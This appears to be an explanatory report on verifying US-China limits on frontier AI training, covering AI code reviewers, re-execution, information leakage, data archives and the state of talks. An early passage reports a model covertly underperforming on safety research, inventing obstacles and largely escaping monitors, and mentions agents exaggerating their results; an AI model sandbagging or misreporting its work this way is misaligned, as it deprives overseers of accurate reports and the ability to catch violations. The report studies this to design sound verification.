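Re-execution and proofs can establish which code and data a developer used, but some rules require judgement about whether a method is new or whether a data set amounts to training in cyberattacks. A human inspector who read enough to decide would learn the secrets too. For this reason, Scher's research ban relied on AI systems to review code. The AI reviewer would work inside the sealed room, and its memory would be wiped afterwards.

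Cankaya describes an early AI inspector that Hausenloy and Li built from Anthropic's Claude. It reads measurements such as a server's power, memory use and temperature, decides whether the server was training a model or running one, estimates the model's size, and lists its reasons. Another early system, Agentic Witnessing, reads private files and answers questions about them only with "true", "false", "unsure" or "error". Each answer carries at most two bits of information, so a single answer can't reveal much, but that leaves open how much an inspector could learn from many.

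The verifier has to believe the answer, and a recent OpenAI report gives a reason not to. *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026) describes how the company's model GPT-6 Astra did worse work on some safety research without saying so. After OpenAI's staff saw it abandon solutions that worked and invent obstacles, researchers gave it matched coding tasks. Astra completed about 10% of the graded items when they presented the work as safety research, and about 16% when they presented it as research on making models more capable. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed essentially no gap. OpenAI's monitoring systems mostly missed the behaviour, and the company didn't find the exact cause.

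That reply depends on the reviewer doing its job and reporting honestly, which AI systems don't always do. In Owen and Bye's experiment, for example, two agents exaggerated how new their methods were. A reviewer that quietly did poor work would be worse than one that refused to work, because it would report no violations, just as an honest reviewer would for a developer who complied. Inspectors shut out of the sealed room would struggle to tell the two reviewers apart.

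The two sides could measure a reviewer's accuracy by giving it files with planted violations. If it misses half of the violations at random, the 300 checks that gave a 95% chance of catching false segments give only 78%, and the verifier needs about 600 to get back to 95%. More checks don't help if the reviewer always misses the same kind of violation, and planted files are a poor test if the model can recognize them. Using several reviewers from different developers would help, as would repeating the reviews later with better models. An agreement would be safer if it used AI reviewers to decide where to look and left the final decision to re-execution or, in serious enough cases, to people.

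### What people have built

After the *Pacing the Frontier* statement of July 2026, two companies described test systems they were developing. In *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, the hardware engineering firm Amodo says it is building a pilot system for re-execution. The pilot runs on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips and combines network taps with a statistical method for checking a model's outputs. Amodo is also working on memory wiping, power analysis and the electronics that would turn network traffic into commitments.

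Lucid Computing, a start-up, is running a test site with H100 servers inside a research cluster, where a government-funded team tries to break the verification methods. The team, not the company, controls the test plan, and it publishes its failures as well as its successes. This testing is more useful than another design on paper, because most of the methods have hardly been tested against a determined opponent.

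MIRI's low-trust system is still only a proposal, as is the Secure Gateway Device. Cankaya calls MIRI's system a working draft and asks engineers and security experts to point out its mistakes. In principle the system needs only parts already on sale, and Cankaya wants a version that states could install within weeks or months. But nobody has yet built the network device that would remove hidden signals using fixed circuits, which are harder to tamper with than software.

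As of late 2026, most working methods apply to finished models. Confidential computing has protected a commercial model during a test, and zero-knowledge proofs can show which model produced an answer. For training, researchers have small demonstrations and detailed plans, but none of these projects has checked a frontier-scale run from the first commitment to a verdict.

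## What would still leak, and could rival states accept it?

A single verdict of "compliant" reveals almost nothing about a training run, but an agreement would produce thousands of verdicts over the years, along with chip registers, power readings and explanations of false alarms, and a rival could study them all together. Daley considers what this would mean for a fairly modest agreement between the United States and China. Each would declare in advance any training run above a certain size and let a joint technical body monitor it. That body would compare reports of chip use with its list of chips, and ask for managed access if something looked wrong. Neither side would have to stop training larger models. Each would give up some secrecy in return for a warning of what the other was doing.

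### What many small answers add up to

The data that show compliance come from the same machines as the data worth stealing. Daley points out that reports of total chip use over time may show how often a laboratory runs experiments, and a record of outages shows how reliable a country's computing is. Anyone who combines these with satellite images, hiring and publications may be able to tell when the next model is due. A rival can also keep the data until it has better AI to analyse them, so the inspected state has to guess what its reports will eventually reveal.

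An AI reviewer with only four possible answers, like Agentic Witnessing, leaks at most two bits per answer. For example, if inspectors ask 300 questions about each of 40 training runs a year, the 12,000 answers leak at most 24,000 bits. That is about 3,000 characters, or roughly a page of text, and some algorithmic insights fit in a sentence. Inspectors could learn that much only by choosing every question to extract a secret. If both sides fix the questions in advance, and the answer is "true" 99% of the time and "false" otherwise, each answer leaks about 0.08 bits on average. The total for the year is then about 120 characters.

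Answers can leak secrets even when every one of them is accurate. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) analyses AI systems that question each other to help an overseer reach a decision. Under its assumptions, slight shifts in the answers can disclose a hidden fact while barely reducing the accuracy of the decision, and the amount disclosed grows at least in proportion to the length of the exchange until little is left to reveal. Breaking off the exchange can also reveal information.

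Zero-knowledge proofs have a related weakness, because the statement they prove may itself reveal too much. *Zero-Knowledge Model Checking* (2026) points out that, in the extreme case, a public specification could be enough to reconstruct the secret system. A proof that a run used 500 billion weights and 20 trillion tokens reveals both numbers to the rival, however good the cryptography. The prover could avoid disclosing them by proving only that the run stayed under 10²⁶ FLOP.

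### How fear of leaks leads to demands for access

Suppose the owner of 100,000 chips agrees to share power readings taken every second. Its engineers then discover that new software can reveal the timing of experiments from these readings, so the owner offers hourly totals instead. These are too coarse to show the pattern of training, so the verifier asks for records of every job the chips have run. The owner suspects that only a spy would want those, and refuses. The verifier now has less information than it started with, and the refusal gives it more reason to be suspicious.

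Daley calls this a feedback loop. Better analysis helps the verifier catch violations from limited data, but also makes it harder to tell what else the verifier could learn, so the owner assumes the worst. Better monitoring can therefore make an agreement less likely. In the Belfer Center seminar *Emerging Technology and the Transparency-Security Tradeoff in Arms Control*, Vaynman raised a similar concern about using small satellites and autonomous vehicles to monitor conventional and nuclear weapons.

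The loop might well start with a false alarm. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) notes that a developer whose permitted work sets off an alarm may not want to reveal that work to clear itself. Such a refusal looks like guilt to the other side, as Iraq's did. Coe and Vaynman note that frequent false alarms make a deal harder to sustain, because a state can comply and still be punished.

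Daley's loop is a prediction, because no two states have negotiated inspections of AI. The history of missile treaties only partly supports it. The United States eased its demands in the INF talks once a worldwide ban changed what inspectors had to prove. The loop is most dangerous when negotiators hold the limit fixed and argue only about access.

### Separating the evidence from the secret

Daley's remedy is a design requirement called filterability. The monitoring system has to separate the evidence of compliance from everything else, rather than rely on inspectors' promises to ignore what they shouldn't see. The inspected state must be able to check what the system collected, kept and passed on. The system's designers would also have to measure how much leaks when a rival asks many questions and combines the answers with other data. The dispute over what the X-ray machine at Votkinsk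 could record was partly about this problem.

Nobody has shown that AI monitoring can meet this standard. Daley cites recent work on minimal disclosure that measured and reduced leakage in six limited verification tasks, but considers it conjecture that a whole monitoring system could keep the two apart against a hostile state. Filters also protect only the official channels. Intelligence agencies could still use other sources, including physical emissions, which Kimpson and colleagues note are known to leak information about a chip's work.

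One practical step is to run an AI reviewer on the developer's premises, which *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* says would give the developer credible evidence that no extra information was leaving. But the developer will also want to know how the reviewer tells permitted work from forbidden work, and could then adjust forbidden work until it passes. Keeping the rules secret from a state would be difficult, and it would be impossible in an agreement that depended on both sides understanding the mechanism.

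### A stolen method and an exposed missile base

If an inspector discovers the weak point of a missile base, that knowledge is useful mainly in a war or a crisis, and the owner can strengthen the base or move the missiles. But a rival that learns a training method can use it in peacetime, in its next permitted training run, and the owner can't undo the leak.

The exposed base might still be the worse loss, since it could leave a country unable to strike back. A country whose training method is copied still has the method and loses only its lead. But a rival that has learned a better way to train models is almost certain to use it, whereas the war in which the base would matter may never happen.

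In Coe and Vaynman's model, anything the inspectors learn adds to M, the value the monitor could get by turning on the inspected state. In the earlier invented example, M could rise by about 1.1, from 13 to 14.1, before the deal failed, and deterring cheating required a detection rate τ of at least 0.39. Suppose M rises in proportion to τ and everything else stays the same. If perfect monitoring would reveal military details worth 2 to the monitor, τ can be as high as 1.1/2, or 0.55, which is above 0.39, so a deal is possible. If it would also reveal training methods worth another 1.5, the limit on τ falls to 1.1/3.5, or about 0.31, and the deal fails because that is too low to deter cheating.

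The model probably understates the danger from copied methods. In the model, the inspected state can protect itself by ending inspections, after which the monitor loses the military advantage they gave it. But ending inspections can't undo the leak of a method, so the state has to decide before the first visit whether it could accept that loss.

### What a cap does to the value of a secret

A binding cap limits what the rival can do with a stolen method. Suppose one state has ten times its rival's compute and a secret method that makes compute go three times as far. Its lead in effective compute is thirtyfold, and would still be tenfold if the rival copied the method. But if both states train at a cap of 10²⁶ FLOP, the lead is threefold before the leak and disappears after it.

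Under the cap, a rival that copies this method can catch up but not pull ahead. This matters little to a state that signed to keep both sides at a similar level, but a state that expected its better algorithms to keep it in front loses its main reason for signing. A cap on training also doesn't limit what a rival gains by stealing a method for running models more cheaply.

The rival would have to use the method on clusters that the owner's side monitors, so the theft might be detected. Scher's automated review of large training runs could check for the method, but the owner would first have to describe its secret to a machine inside the rival's data centre. Finding the method wouldn't prove theft, because rival laboratories often arrive at the same idea. An accused state that had committed to its research files before the inspection could open them to show that it already had the method.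 A state without such files might still have discovered the method on its own after the inspection. Monitoring might therefore discourage copying, but it would rarely give the owner proof of theft.

### Guarding the archive

Verification also creates a data archive that a rival could break into and steal from without corrupting an inspector. The declared run in the earlier example would leave 10,000 snapshots of at least a terabyte each. Under the scheme in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, the inspected party has to store all the data it fingerprints for as long as the agreement requires.

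A guarded archive with no outside connection would be hard to reach. But the files start out on the developer's ordinary systems, which are more exposed. This matters more as AI models get better at breaking into networks.

Encrypting the files would help, but the encryption may be broken while the secrets still matter. A large enough quantum computer could break much of the public-key encryption in use today. In August 2024 the US standards agency NIST published its first standards for cryptography designed to resist such machines.

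Secrets that leave the country in encrypted form are most at risk, because a rival can store them until someone breaks the encryption. Commitments are safer because a fingerprint of a few dozen characters can't contain a terabyte of weights. A rival couldn't recover the weights from it even after completely breaking the formula that produced it. Such a break would be a greater risk to the verifier, because the owner might then be able to produce a different file with the same fingerprint.

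Most AI secrets go out of date sooner than nuclear ones. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025) estimates the storage its system would need for 30 years of records, and a warhead design may still be dangerous after that long. Stolen model weights lose much of their value within a year or two. An agreement could therefore let developers delete old files after a few years. Inspectors would then be unable to recheck old runs with better software, an option Cankaya wants to keep.

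### Letting someone else look

A neutral body that reported only its verdict would need the trust of both states. Coe and Vaynman explain that the monitoring state might fear that the body would hide evidence of cheating, while the inspected state might fear that its rival had infiltrated the body. The second fear came true in Iraq, where the CIA reportedly used the UN inspectors' visits to coordinate with coup plotters. An AI inspectorate would be an even more attractive target, since its staff would need to understand the training code they read and might need to remember only a sentence's worth to leak a secret.

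*Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda and McKeon, 2026) explains that the IAEA, often suggested as a model for verifying limits on AI, mostly checks that each state's civilian nuclear programme stays civilian. Rivals that limit each other's weapons agree on their own procedures for checking them. Writers on AI often confuse the two arrangements.

In *Who Watches?*, Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues (2026) reviewed past arms control in a short research project. They found that the best predictor of who did the inspecting was whether an agreement was between two states or many. International bodies also played a disproportionate part in inspections between adversaries, which they take as a sign that an institution's credibility matters. They propose starting with two-sided arrangements, in which governments oversee laboratories, while preparing a wider institution. That seems realistic, but the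 first inspectors would then work for one of the rivals.

### Trading secrets, or choosing a cruder limit

Mutual inspection would reveal some of each side's secrets to the other, which is a fair exchange only if the secrets are worth about the same. Chinese companies publish the weights of many of their best models, while the leading American companies keep theirs private, so the Americans would probably lose more from equal access. During the Cold War, the Soviets had more to lose. Coe and Vaynman found that the United States favoured inspections partly because it believed its open society already put it at a disadvantage to the closed Soviet one.

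Reciprocal access is difficult even for competitors in the same country. *The US and China Begin a Dialogue on AI* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI nearly agreed earlier in 2026 to stress-test each other's models. Because these models were public, the companies would have risked far less than by opening a training run to inspectors.

The two sides could instead share the methods they are afraid of losing, but that would loosen the cap. Suppose each side has a different secret that doubles the value of its compute, and their effects multiply when combined. Sharing them would raise the effective compute of a 10²⁶ FLOP run from 2 × 10²⁶ to 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, so negotiators would have to halve the cap to keep it equally strict. Governments are also moving away from sharing. EconoTimes' *United States Joins Eight Partners in AI Safeguard Accord* (2026) reports that nine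 governments agreed in November to identify and safeguard AI technologies exposed to risks involving China.

The Carnegie Endowment (2026) proposes sharing less sensitive information, on emerging threats and on the best ways to detect dangerous abilities in models. This could help the two sides agree on tests for a capability cap, but it would not protect the training methods that inspectors might see.

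The remaining option is a cruder limit that inspectors can check without seeing much. Coe and Vaynman point to the nuclear deal with Iran, which provided for thorough monitoring of reactors and centrifuge plants but no monitoring of the military bases where Iran had reportedly tested explosives. They argue that Iran might have found perfect transparency too dangerous to accept, and that imperfect transparency may be enough.

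A cruder limit can also forbid more than necessary. Coe and Vaynman observe that the great powers of the interwar years could have banned the manufacture of all motor vehicles, which would have saved inspectors from having to distinguish military vehicles from civilian ones. But such a ban would have harmed the civilian economy. A cap on the total number of AI chips has the same drawback on a smaller scale, because it restricts ordinary customers as well as forbidden training runs.

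Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) try to reduce that drawback in a draft agreement that the United States and China would lead. It would limit the scale of training, rely heavily on tracking chips, and preserve access to current AI applications that they consider safe. It would also restrict dangerous research, but inspectors can't verify that restriction by tracking chips. Without the research restriction, the agreement would be much easier for rivals to accept, but better algorithms would weaken it every year.

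A cruder limit is the most promising of these options because it requires the least trust. But it also leaves the most room for undetected cheating, so governments would have to decide how much cheating they could tolerate.

### How much checking is enough?

In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to enforce a ban on all nuclear tests, and the United States asked for seven. Suppose that instruments recorded 20 suspicious tremors a year and one of them was a secret test. Inspectors choosing sites at random would have a 15% chance of visiting the right one with three inspections and a 35% chance with seven. Scientists can estimate the chance of catching a violation, but politicians decide how much risk to accept, a point Daley takes from Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification.

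Politicians can also exploit the remaining doubt. A state could muffle an underground nuclear test by setting it off in a large enough cavity. Opponents of the test ban stressed how well this might work, while supporters stressed how hard it would be and the consequences of being caught. Opponents of an AI cap could similarly point to the possibility of spreading training runs over many small sites. Some of their objections would expose real defects, while others would be attempts to block the agreement by demanding perfect verification.

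Panda likewise considers politics the main obstacle to nuclear verification and warns against planning for the worst case. Dodge and Hochberg oppose such agreements altogether in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* (2026), so a higher detection rate is unlikely to persuade them.

Others are more hopeful. In *AI Verification*, Harack (2026) expects new tools to make rules credible without forcing states or companies to expose their secrets. In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Baker (2023) concludes that preparation could reduce the foreseeable difficulties to a level that nuclear arms control has managed. States would need secure, affordable ways to check chips without learning secrets. They would also need to build an incomplete verification system early, with the authority to close its gaps quickly once they had the political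 will. Baker's case concerns AI development that depends on thousands of specialised chips, so it is weaker for research that needs only a few.

Daley wants the two sides to test monitoring methods together before their positions become fixed. Scientists from several countries spent two decades developing and testing ideas that later went into the verification system for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. AI changes too fast for that timetable, so Daley proposes short rounds of testing that would measure what each method detects, what it leaks and how quickly it gives warning. A panel that both sides trusted could keep sensitive details secret and publish its conclusions with their range of uncertainty.

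### How far the talks have gone

Official talks have not reached verification. China announced an AI dialogue as a formal result of the May 2026 summit in Beijing, but the United States was slower to issue a matching statement, according to the Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. In September, US officials proposed that each country alert the other to AI incidents serious enough to threaten national security. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, reports that they kept chip export controls out of the discussion, although China has consistently wanted to reopen that subject. The two sides agreed to keep talking despite American accusations of AI theft, according to Lim and Kok (2026) in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*.

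The White House summary of that month's summit called the talks a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and promised another exchange by November, along with a channel for reporting incidents. The Chinese summary mentioned continuing dialogue and keeping AI under human control. *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan, 2026) points out that the arrangements have no means of verification or enforcement and would not restrain either side's development of AI. It describes them as confidence-building measures, voluntary steps that make accidents and misunderstandings less likely.

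The Institute for Progress (IFP) recommends using the dialogue to prepare verification measures. Researchers from both countries have unofficially begun to do so. In November 2026 the Safe AI Forum published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a paper by twelve Chinese and Western authors. They examine how to turn broad goals for AI into concrete claims that someone can check. They discuss three complementary approaches, based on oversight, proofs and infrastructure, and ways for the two countries to develop verification technology that both can trust. Some methods are more mature than others, and the authors expect that finding arrangements both countries can accept will take more research, testing and discussion with officials and companies.
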